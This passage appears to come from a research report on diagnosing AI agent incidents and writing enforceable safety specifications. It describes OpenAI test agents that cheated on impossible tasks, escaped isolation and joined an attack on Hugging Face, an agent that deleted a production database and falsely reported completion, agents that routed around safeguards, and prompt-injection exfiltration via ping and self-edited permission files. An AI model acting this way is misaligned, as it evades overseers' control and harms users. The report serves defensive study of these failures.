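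Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of each of 208 harmful runs. They stopped each run just before its first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, first with nothing changed and then with one edit at a time. They counted an edit as removing a cause if it at least halved the harm, the drop was too large to be explained by chance, and a neutral note in the same place did not have the same effect.

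At least one edit passed this test in 118 of the runs, and more than one did in 62 of these. The most common cause, in 63 runs, was that the task asked for the harmful step or pressured the agent to take it. Adding a warning about the hazard, either early or late, worked in 53 runs, and repeating the rule in the user's message worked in 32. Removing text written by an attacker worked in only 13, which is consistent with prompt injection being rare among the real-world harms.

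Wang and colleagues label the 53 runs "never saw the hazard", but the experiment shows only that a warning would have changed the agent's choice. A model that judged 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found that in 64 of them the agent had already read a tool output that revealed the hazard, and in none had it named the hazard before acting.

In another 42 of the 208 runs, the agent kept choosing the harmful step even with a warning directly in front of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of these and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. Another 14 runs were slips that the model seldom repeated. The remaining 34 have no established cause, which is unsurprising because the test is strict. It compares only five choices made with an edit to five made without it, and the edit passes only if the number of harmful choices falls from five to zero, so weaker causes go undetected.

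### How much can one replication tell us?

All the replications run in simulated environments with invented data, and nearly all use the same simple software to connect the model to its tools, so a commercial product might behave differently. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten replications of destructive actions and found that the products caused harm about as often as the same models did in the simulation. Codex CLI caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, the same as its model in the simulation, and Claude Code did so in 3 of 30, compared with 4 of 30 for its model. This is reassuring for those ten replications, but they don't include payments, browsing or email.

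The independence of the builders is more of a concern. Wang and colleagues tested how much the results depended on who built a replication by having GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents from the incident records, without seeing the existing versions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent, the new versions led to harm in 11 of 30 runs and the existing ones in 11 of 33. But only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same outcome, repeated or not, in both versions.

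Some of this disagreement could be chance. An agent that causes harm 40% of the time will get through three runs without harm about one time in five. More runs would help with that, and they cost little, since a full replication with all five models, from the search for reports to the diagnosis, costs about $3.28. But more runs of the same build won't help if the builder misunderstood the incident. The totals across many replications are therefore more trustworthy than the verdict on any one, and a developer who plans to base a property on a single incident should want at least two independent rebuilds.

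A failed replication doesn't rule out the suspected cause either. Of the 12 replications that never reproduced the failure, 7 involved destructive actions or cloud systems, including a version of the disputed Kiro incident. The reports described the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output that led to it, so the builders had to guess the rest. The failure to reproduce Kiro's deletion therefore doesn't show whether the Financial Times or Amazon was right.

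### The Hugging Face incident

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct only part of the chain of events in an incident. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) referred throughout to an "attacker" and said the company did not know which model the agents used.

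The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. They had been taking cybersecurity tests in environments that OpenAI meant to keep isolated, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of METR's investigation, agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat, began to coordinate on a shared message board, and in some cases joined the attack. A defence based on the July account would have concentrated on hostile outsiders, while one based on the later account would also address the isolation of OpenAI's test environments and what agents do when they can't complete a task.

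Wang and colleagues could rebuild only the first step, the coordination, because the escape depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure, which an offline test can't reproduce. They placed 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they could not finish, because the key they needed had gone to another agent. When one line in a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for their keys. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

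The listed board was therefore enough to start the coordination in this setting. In a separate version with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That version also included a sentence about scoring that the reports don't mention, so we can't tell from it whether the rule had any effect. The experiments give some support to a property that keeps shared services away from test agents. Neither provides evidence about how the agents got out, so a property about the escape has to rest on OpenAI's internal investigation.

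### What does an investigator need?

That investigation required unusual access. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Hugging Face had earlier reconstructed the timeline of the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. Outsiders don't have this kind of access or such a log for most incidents.

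In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe what information companies should keep so that incidents can be investigated. They borrow from aviation and other fields that trace accidents through a chain of causes, and they sort the causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and the code around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, excessive access or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. In Lemkin's case, a freeze that existed only as text would be a system factor, the shared database a contextual factor, and the inference from an empty query a cognitive error.

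To tell these apart, Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to retain three sorts of record:

- Complete activity logs, with the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including filters. The logs should contain the prompts, outside content such as web pages, any written reasoning and the final actions, along with times and identifiers for the session and model.
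- Documentation of the system, including its exact version and settings and a log of what changed between versions. For serious incidents, investigators may also need secure access to the original model and code.
- Details of the tools, including what the agent tried to do with them, what they returned, how the agent got access, and what state they were in before, during and after the event.

Much of this is private, so they suggest that public reports contain redacted logs and that companies give investigators the full versions on request.

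The public record often has too little detail to test a reported cause. In the case of EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the record whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better detection might fix the first problem but not the second. A year later, EchoLeak was among the 12 cases that Wang and colleagues could not replicate. Of the 51 replications that failed at first, 11 needed a product detail that the reports had left out.

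The agent's written reasoning is the easiest of these records to misuse. Ezell and colleagues value it because a false assumption or a plan to cheat sometimes appears there in plain words, but they warn that it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision. The reasoning can suggest a cause, which a controlled rerun can then test.

Reruns are possible only while the records exist. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer when an incident needs investigation or an agent does risky work, such as handling money. By their account, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If a customer notices six weeks later that an agent has leaked a password, the log that could show why may already have been deleted.

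## What kinds of property can an observed failure reveal?

Even a complete log covers only one run, which is sometimes too little evidence. A single log can prove that an agent broke the rule "never delete production data without approval", but it generally can't prove that an agent let a secret influence a public message. Computer scientists worked out why long before language-model agents existed, and investigators can use their classification of requirements to decide how many runs to look for.

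### Safety properties

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A safety property, in their sense, rules out some "bad thing", which need not be dangerous. Serving requests out of order would count. Formally, $\varphi$ is a safety property if, for every trace $\tau$ that violates it,

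$$\exists i\;\;\forall \beta:\;\; \tau_{\le i}\,\beta \not\models \varphi$$

Here $\tau_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the trace, $\beta$ is any continuation, and $\not\models$ means "violates". So a violation happens by an identifiable step, and no later step can undo it.

"No deletion without prior approval" is a safety property. Lemkin's rollback recovered his data, but it did not remove the unapproved deletion from the trace. A log that ends right after such a deletion is enough to refute the claim that the agent always follows the rule, even if the agent breaks it only once in a million runs.

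The bad thing can also build up over many steps. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a payments assistant that must not send any recipient more than a fixed total per day. The violation occurs at the transfer that takes the total over the cap, even if every transfer is small.

### Liveness properties

A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, mention a medical information system that must eventually notify patients whenever someone accesses their records. Suppose an agent runs this system, opens a record on Monday and has sent nothing by Friday. It could still send the notification on Saturday, so the log doesn't refute the requirement. Alpern and Schneider turn this observation into a definition. A property $\varphi$ is a liveness property if, for every finite trace $\rho$,

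$$\exists \beta:\;\; \rho\,\beta \models \varphi$$

However a run begins, some continuation satisfies the property, so no finite log can refute it.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the instruction "delete the old backups, but only after I approve" combines the safety property that the agent waits for approval with the liveness property that it eventually deletes the backups. A log can show that the agent didn't wait for approval, but not that it will never delete the backups.

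The problem is less severe in practice because most agent runs end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, evaluates properties over finite traces because an agent's plan is a finite sequence of actions. "Eventually" then means "before the run ends", and a finished run with no notification violates the requirement. But an agent may leave a background job running or resume the next day. Someone has to decide when the run is over, which amounts to setting a deadline.

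### What can a monitor enforce?

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that track a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a policy. Such a monitor has to evaluate each run by itself, because it has no access to other runs. It can't allow a violation that later steps might repair, because the program might stop before then. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that any policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property.

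A deadline turns "eventually notify the patient" into a safety property. If the limit is 50 further steps by the agent, a monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before the limit passes. If the limit is 24 hours, halting the agent doesn't help, because time keeps passing. A log can still show that 24 hours went by without a notification. So a single run can reveal violations of some requirements that a monitor can't enforce by halting the agent.

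Even the enforceable version may leave the patient without a reply, because the monitor can keep the agent within its 50 steps by halting it. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce, in which a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but can't make the seller provide the service.

Ray extends this result to agents whose actions are irreversible. He considers a gate that approves or blocks each action before it happens and never interferes with a compliant run. No such gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a compliant run in which the confirmation would have come next. A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce the property by delaying the payment until the agent issues the confirmation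 and then releasing both.

The same idea would help with the medical records, where a developer could require the agent to notify the patient before it opens a record. This requirement is a safety property that a gate can enforce, though patients may occasionally receive a notification about an access that never took place.

### Requirements that take two runs to refute

Clarkson and Schneider represent a system as the set of its possible traces. An ordinary property applies to each trace separately, while a hyperproperty applies to the whole set, so it can also depend on how the traces relate to one another.

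The best-known example is noninterference. In its original form, from Goguen and Meseguer, removing the commands of users with high security clearance must not change what users with low clearance see. Another form, which is easier to test, compares two runs directly:

$$\forall t,t'\in T:\;\; \mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t')\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{obs}(t)=\mathrm{obs}(t')$$

$T$ is the system's set of traces, $\mathrm{low}(t)$ is the public input in trace $t$, and $\mathrm{obs}(t)$ is what an outsider observes. If two traces in $T$ have the same public input, the outsider must observe the same thing in both, whatever the secrets are.

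This is too strict for most assistants, which need some private data to be useful. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, use the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal whether a slot is free but not why it is busy. They write $\mathrm{hi}(t)$ for the private context, $D$ for the part of it that the assistant may use, and $\alpha$ for the parts of the output that the policy covers. The requirement becomes

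$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t')\,\wedge\, D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t'))\;\Rightarrow\;\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

In one example, the same slots are free in two runs. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when that busy slot holds a confidential interview. Either offer is harmless by itself, but together they violate the requirement.

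A single run can never violate the formula, because it is always true when $t$ and $t'$ are the same run. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a monitor that watches one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. They also asked nine language models to approve or block each step in pairs of runs like these. Eight models blocked nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked a step in 3 of 30, compared with 1 of 30 for harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and the other flagged 17.

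Some requirements take more than two runs to refute. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into $k$ shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run reveals one share, an investigator needs $k$ runs to show that the system has revealed the secret.

### When the model is random

The pair of calendar runs is conclusive only if the assistant is deterministic. An assistant that flips a coin to choose between two free slots will make different offers in half of all pairs, even if it never looks at why a slot is busy. A model that flags every pair with different offers would raise many false alarms about such an assistant. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in their example could come from a harmless tie-break.

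Generalized noninterference, a policy discussed by Clarkson and Schneider, allows for randomness by requiring only that every public behaviour remain possible whatever the secret is. For any two runs, the system must also be capable of a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public behaviour of the other. No finite set of runs can refute this, because the missing run might be the next to appear. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains that requirements of the form "for all runs there exists another" generally can't be monitored without further knowledge of the system.

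Another way is to require the public behaviour to remain equally likely. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, start from this definition and then weaken it for programs that may never finish. In simplified notation, for every public input $x$, every pair of secrets $s$ and $s'$, and every observation $o$,

$$\Pr[o\mid x,s]=\Pr[o\mid x,s']$$

Repeated runs can provide evidence against this version. Suppose the assistant offers the earlier slot in 14 of 20 runs when the hidden appointment is an interview and in 6 of 20 when it is an ordinary meeting. If the kind of appointment made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. This comparison works like a matched control, with the private fact in place of the hazard. Such evidence is never proof because, as Pandey and colleagues show, any finite sample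 could come from an agent that leaks or from one that doesn't.

They ran such an audit on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 80 runs in which the free slots stayed fixed and only the hidden reason varied. Their first analysis found a statistically significant leak. When they read the outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions, and that their software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. They concluded that the agent had not leaked. The mistake shows how much an audit's result depends on $\alpha$, the choice of which differences matter.

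A developer can also make such a test unnecessary by giving the component that writes the proposal only the list of free slots, so the reasons can't influence what it offers.

### Rates and consistency

Agents can also fail by treating identical requests differently. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. It also cites New York City's chatbot, which gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked the same question.

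Two runs can conclusively refute the hyperproperty "identical requests get the same decision." They don't reveal which decision was wrong, and an agent that wrongly refused every refund would satisfy the property. The airline agent might still satisfy probabilistic noninterference, since private information doesn't affect the odds if the agent decides every refund by the same coin flip. The airline has to decide whether to forbid random decisions altogether or only improper influences on their odds.

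A required success rate is harder to refute. Clarkson and Schneider show that no finite set of runs can refute a limit on the average response time across all runs, because enough fast responses later could bring the average back under the limit. Likewise, enough later successes could offset any batch of failures. Evidence about a rate is therefore statistical, and strict targets need a lot of it.

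The Princeton researchers tested 14 models and ran each task five times. Five runs are enough to expose a very erratic agent, but one that denies a valid refund 10% of the time would still give the same answer in all five about 59% of the time. They suggest that agents working alone in critical domains will probably need to be at least 99.9% reliable. To be 95% confident that an agent meets that standard, a tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.

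More runs also show the pattern of failures. Princeton University's response points out that two models can have the same accuracy even though one fails on the same few tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks in each run. A developer could keep the first model away from the tasks it gets wrong, but couldn't do this with the second.

### Requirements about meaning

Some requirements, such as "the advice is not misleading", are difficult to state in any of these forms. A true statement can mislead, depending partly on what the reader already believes, which the trace doesn't record. A developer could instead require every price in an answer to match the current price list. A single trace can show a violation of this requirement, but an answer could satisfy it and still mislead by leaving out a fee.

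Other requirements are exact except for one vague term. For example, Ray's assistant must never email personally identifying information to a recipient who is not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but deciding whether a message contains such information takes a judge, such as a language model, that is sometimes wrong. Ray treats the policy as an ordinary safety property if the judge's answers are correct. If they aren't, the check that blocks emails has to trade off missing violations against blocking harmless emails, and a better decision rule can't remove that trade-off without better information.

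The difficulty remains when a language model writes the formal statement. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. These figures come from a single benchmark on planning problems, so they may not carry over to safety rules.

### Classifying five failures

The same failure can violate several requirements, and the evidence it provides depends on which one the investigator has in mind.

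| Failure | Possible requirement | Kind | What can refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the wrong database | The agent deletes data only in the database that the task names | Safety | One trace |
| Private detail in an email | No email to an outsider contains a value from a private field | Safety | One trace |
| | Private data does not influence emails to outsiders | Hyperproperty (noninterference) | Two runs, or repeated runs if the model is random |
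| Notification never sent | The agent eventually notifies the patient | Liveness | No finite trace |
| | The agent notifies the patient within 24 hours | Safety | One trace covering the 24 hours |
| False completion report | The agent reports success only if a defined check would pass | Safety | One trace that includes the result of the check |
| Different outcomes on identical tasks | Identical requests get the same decision | Hyperproperty | Two runs |
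| | At least 99.9% of requests get the right decision | Rate | Many runs, with statistical confidence only |

The private detail is the easiest of these to misclassify. If an email contains a customer's exact account number, that one trace shows that the agent broke the rule about private fields. But if the agent reads a medical file and therefore writes that the customer is "going through a difficult time", the rule would miss it. A judge might catch that hint. If the file only changes which appointment the agent offers, though, the email may contain no hint, and only a comparison between runs can provide evidence of the file's influence.

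Judging the false completion report requires knowing both what happened and what the report meant. When Ash claimed that the secret was gone, its owner could refute the claim by finding the email in his mailbox, because "gone" had a fairly clear meaning. If an agent reports that it has "cleaned up" a folder, someone must decide what counts as a clean folder before a trace can show that the report was false.

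## How is an observed failure turned into a formal specification?

One trace can refute a safety property, but a developer still has to choose which property to write. The Replit deletion violated many possible rules, such as "never run `npm run db:push`" and "never give test code a password to the live database." Either rule would have stopped the command that the agent said it ran, but they differ in how many other failures they would prevent and how much ordinary work they would block. A rule that prevents one incident and little else is overfitted to it, like a statistical model that matches past data too closely and so predicts new data badly.

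### Four drafts of a rule for the Replit deletion

The four drafts below are illustrations, not rules that Replit has published. The narrowest one copies the command from the incident. If $a_i$ is the agent's $i$-th tool call, the rule is

$$\forall i:\;\; \mathrm{text}(a_i) \neq \texttt{npm run db:push}$$

A monitor can check a ban on `db:push` using only the text of each command. But the agent could get the same result by writing the database commands itself or by saving the script under another name. The ban would also miss Wang and colleagues' rebuild of the incident, in which the records disappeared when the agent ran `make test`. It would also block `db:push` on a separate development database, where applying table definitions is routine work.

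Agents can find ways around narrow blocks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for users. A safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents switched to unsafe routes that it didn't block, so in most settings they still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. No one has replicated this result yet.

A better draft describes the effect of a command instead of its text:

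$$\forall i:\;\; \mathrm{destroys}(a_i) \Rightarrow \mathrm{target}(a_i) \neq \mathrm{production}$$

Here "destroys" means that the call removes or overwrites stored data. This ban covers the renamed script and the test run, but it is much harder to check. Before a call runs, the monitor has to determine what the call will do and which database it will reach. It can't rely on the environment's name, because Lemkin's database was shared, and a monitor that relied on the label "test" would have allowed the deletion. It is better to check at the database, since every command must go through it, whichever script sent it.

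The production ban blocks some legitimate work, such as deleting a customer's record at the customer's request. If development and production share a database, it would also block many table changes during development. That would be annoying, but it would have alerted Lemkin's team that the database was shared. The ban doesn't cover harm that destroys no data, such as adding fake records to real ones.

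To let the owner make exceptions, the rule can require an earlier approval for the particular object $o$, such as a table:

$$\forall i,o:\;\; \mathrm{destroys}(a_i,o)\wedge \mathrm{production}(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j<i:\; \mathrm{approves}_j(\mathrm{owner}(o),\,o)$$

Approval covers only the table it names, so a general "go ahead" isn't enough. The monitor has to receive the approval directly from the user, perhaps through a button, because the agent's claim that the user agreed is not evidence. The monitor also has to identify the user. Ash, the agent that wiped its own email setup, had approval from a researcher who wasn't its owner.

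Approvals never expire under this formula, so an owner who approves clearing a table on Monday has also approved clearing it on Friday, after new records have arrived. A developer could fix this by making each approval valid for one action on one version of the table, but the monitor would then have to track versions too. The rule also can't ensure that the owner understands the request. If an agent mistakenly describes a table as empty when asking to reset it, the owner might well agree. Overnight work that needs approval would also have to wait until someone is awake to give it.

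The last draft doesn't mention commands at all:

$$\forall c \in \mathrm{Cred}(\mathrm{test}):\;\; \mathrm{reach}(c)\cap \mathrm{Production}=\varnothing$$

$\mathrm{Cred}(\mathrm{test})$ is the set of credentials available in the environment where the agent works, and $\mathrm{reach}(c)$ is the set of databases that credential $c$ can open. An auditor can check the rule before the agent starts by listing the credentials and their permissions, without interpreting any command or knowing that a freeze is in force. The rule would have stopped `db:push`, the rebuilt test run and a careless engineer using the same credentials. The check has to run again whenever the credentials change, because a user might paste a live password into a configuration file during a session.

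The credential rule doesn't cover changes that reach production by another route, such as the table changes that Replit carries over when a user publishes an app. It also stops the agent from diagnosing a fault that appears only in live data. A team could use the credential rule for everyday work and a separate session under the approval rule for repairs.

Developers can't use the trace of the incident to choose among the drafts, since each would have stopped the command in it. They can check for overfitting as statisticians do, by holding some data back. They could write the rule from Lemkin's account and then test it on the rebuilt version, where the command ban fails immediately. They should also test it on the matched control, where the harm can't happen, so any block is a false alarm.

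### Starting from what people could lose

Another way to avoid copying an incident is to start from a hazard analysis instead. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from aviation and autonomous vehicles. Engineers use it to find hazards in how the parts of a system interact, because a system can fail even when every part works.

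The paper's example is a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 PM, and the user agrees. No attacker is involved and all three tools work, but the agent then sends Bob an email titled "Rescheduled due to STD treatment appointment".

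The analysis starts with the people affected, who are the user and the other attendees. The developers list what each of them values and turn each value into a possible loss. The user could lose privacy through a leak, and the attendees could lose timely news through a delay. The developers then ask which behaviour of the system could cause each loss, decide which losses are worth preventing, and write requirements. In the example, the first requirement is that notification emails contain only essential details of the event, with no private reasons unless the user authorises them. The second is that the agent must promptly notify the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

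A program can't check words like "essential" and "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues refine each requirement into a specification:

- An information-flow rule makes the details of every event private to people who aren't attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private, and each email must exclude data that is private to its recipient.
- An ordering rule requires every change to an event to be directly followed by one email to each attendee.

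Bob is attending the meeting, so he may learn about it but not about the appointment. This works even if no model detects that the appointment's title is sensitive, whereas a language model screening outgoing email would have to detect that every time.

The two rules can still conflict. The agent picked 3 PM because of the appointment, so on a strict reading the new time is derived from private information and must not be sent to Bob, but the ordering rule requires the agent to email him about the change. Doshi and colleagues let users confirm privacy labels, which could resolve the conflict. They also mention a stricter policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed events. This would prevent the leak, but an agent that has to list events to find a clash could then never notify anyone. A developer who started from the leaked email alone might have adopted that policy without noticing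 this problem. The hazard analysis makes it obvious because it already lists the attendees' need to be told about changes.

To enforce the rules, Doshi and colleagues sort actions into those the system always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking and those the user must confirm. They want few confirmations because people who see too many stop paying attention to them. The rules also need labels, such as "private" on an event's title. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools supply these labels through an extended version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A tool that labels private data as public would defeat the information-flow rule.

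They checked the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, whose analyser tries every possible trace up to a fixed size. Without the rules, it quickly found traces in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none. It still found traces in which the agent rescheduled a meeting and notified people properly, which shows that the rules don't prevent leaks just by forbidding everything. The check covers short traces of a simplified model, so it is good evidence that the rules are compatible but weaker evidence about a deployed agent.

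A hazard analysis that doesn't start from an incident can't overfit to one, but it can miss hazards the developers fail to imagine, as Lemkin's team failed to imagine the shared database. Reviewing past incidents can help developers think of hazards they might otherwise miss. Doshi and colleagues also restrict their method to agents with a narrow task, because precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. Replit's agent can run almost any command, which makes it much closer to a general-purpose agent.

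### Asking which security principle an attack broke

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) try to generalise from individual incidents. They describe 11 attacks on real products and ask which long-established security principles each one violated. In their case descriptions, all 11 violated secure information flow, which governs where data may go and whose instructions may be followed. Six violated least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the permissions it needs. Four violated complete mediation, and three violated tamper resistance, meaning that an attacker could alter a part of the system that other parts trusted.

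One of the attacks targeted Claude Code, which required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains. It allowed `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without approval. The attacker hid instructions in a code file to make the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker.

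Adding `ping` to the list of commands that need approval would overfit to this one failure. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest limiting `ping` and similar tools to trusted or approved domains. This is broader, but a developer still has to know which tools are similar. The principle of secure information flow suggests a rule about the data instead: nothing from a file of secrets may reach an unapproved domain through any tool. This wider rule is worth the trouble because an agent may have several ways to leak data. Another coding agent, Devin, could leak secrets through shell commands, its browser and images it displayed, so blocking each channel separately would have taken at least three rules.

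Sometimes the principle leads directly to a precise property. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit its own settings file, and injected instructions made it add malicious commands to the list of commands it could run automatically. Tamper resistance suggests the rule "no action by the agent changes the file that sets its permissions". A single trace can show a violation, and a monitor can enforce the rule by controlling writes to that file.

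Least privilege is harder to make precise because the necessary permissions depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. Each request therefore needs its own policy, perhaps created when the agent's context already contains untrusted text. Christodorescu and colleagues leave the problem of creating these policies open.

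All 11 cases have an attacker, so they poorly represent the accidents that make up most of Wang and colleagues' record of real-world harm. The principles also apply to accidents. For example, the credential rule for Replit is least privilege applied to a database.

### Learning rules from failures

New failures keep appearing once an agent is in use, and writing a rule for each takes time. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the rules and ordinary software to decide which take effect. A parser first turns each agent action into a record with fixed fields, such as the action, the data, the recipient and the authorisation. A rule combines a condition on these fields with a decision. For example, a rule might refuse any action that sends confidential data to an external recipient.

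From time to time the system receives labels marking which of its past decisions were right. The model looks at the failures and proposes changes to the rules. A checker rejects any set of rules in which two rules would give opposite decisions on some possible event. Suppose one rule refuses every deletion in production and another allows every deletion the owner has approved. They conflict on an approved deletion in production. The checker returns the conflict to the model, which could resolve it by limiting the first rule to unapproved deletions.

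The system scores each remaining candidate on repair, which is how well it corrects the recent failures, and regression, which is how much it spoils decisions that were previously right. It drops any candidate that another one beats on both, then picks the candidate whose weaker score is best. A rule that refused every database command would repair the Replit failure but score badly on regression, because it would also refuse ordinary queries that the old rules had correctly allowed.

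Both measures use past events, so a rule can score well and still be overfitted. VEPA therefore keeps a new rule inactive until there is enough evidence for it. If $s$ past labels agree with the rule's decision and $c$ disagree, the system models the rule's error rate $q$ as

$$q \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_0+c,\;\beta_0+s)$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ express what the operator assumed before seeing any labels. The rule becomes active only when a high quantile of this distribution, which is a cautious estimate of the error rate, falls below a set limit. Later labels can deactivate it again.

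This can be quite cautious. With $\alpha_0=\beta_0=1$, which treats all error rates as equally likely at first, and the 95% quantile, a rule that rests on a single incident has an estimated error rate of up to 78%. These settings are illustrative and aren't VEPA's own. Bringing the estimate below 10% would take 28 agreeing labels and no disagreeing ones. A reviewer can label attempts that someone stopped in time, so the labels needn't come from 28 deletions. But a rule against a rare disaster could still stay inactive for a long time, and a team that has just lost its database would probably want to switch the rule on by hand.

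Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA in rounds on three benchmarks of agent behaviour. In each round, it judged a batch of events before receiving their labels. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a guardrail misses dangers or refuses harmless actions. By the last round, the active rules covered 80% to 89% of new events. On the events they covered, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.02 and 0.09 above the best alternative. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, it scored about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA, a system that stores its lessons as ordinary text. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, VEPA's score fell to about 0.81 but remained higher than the others.

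On these benchmarks, removing the checker, which prevents faulty and contradictory rules, lowered the score by 0.13. Letting rules take effect without waiting for evidence, a wait meant to protect against overfitting, lowered it by only 0.03.

A score of around 0.8 means that the rules still make many mistakes. VEPA guarantees only that the same record always gets the same decision and that no two active rules contradict each other. Both guarantees apply only after a language model has done the parsing. If the model recorded Lemkin's database as a test database, even a correct rule about production databases would allow the deletion every time. VEPA can also learn only rules that its fixed fields can express. If no field recorded which databases a credential can open, VEPA could not learn the credential rule from any number of deletions.

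### Using rules that are already written down

Developers often state rules for an agent before anything goes wrong. AgentPex, a tool for evaluating agents, extracts rules from their prompts so that recorded runs can be checked against them. In Lemkin's project, such a tool could have extracted the rule in replit.md that every change needs explicit permission. That rule is even stricter than the approval rule above, and it was available before the deletion. But prompts cover only the dangers their writers thought of, so this method could have produced the credential rule only if someone had already written it down.

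Specification mining looks for rules in a program's code and documentation. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that reads what a function is supposed to do and infers a property that should hold for all inputs. It then uses a testing tool to search for an input that violates the property. For example, the agent inferred that samples from the Wald probability distribution must be positive. It found that the function for drawing them in NumPy, a widely used Python library, sometimes returned negative numbers, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

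The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 packages. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of them and found that 56% described real bugs. Among the reports that a model had ranked highest, 86% did. One report they sent to maintainers concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had inferred that the date must be a Sunday, which seems a safe property. The maintainers replied that the non-Sunday dates were intended because the function handles different calendar systems. Maaz and colleagues concluded that when code depends on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

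Mining can also turn a hazard into a requirement. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the README describes the shared database, so a mining tool might reasonably treat the sharing as intended and write a specification that preserves it.

Language models can't yet take over the review either. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of specifications that models wrote for Verus, a program verification tool. Some specifications accepted wrong outputs, others rejected correct ones, and models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

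### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Some failures can be recognized without inferring a rule. If a program crashes while reading a file, something is wrong, whatever the program is for. Fuzzing is a testing method that relies on this, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, a developer writes a harness, a short program that passes the generated input to the library's functions. Many open-source projects already maintain harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs them continuously.

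In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used these harnesses as specifications, as described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). A fuzz test tries one input at a time. The corresponding theorem covers every input $x$ below a size limit:

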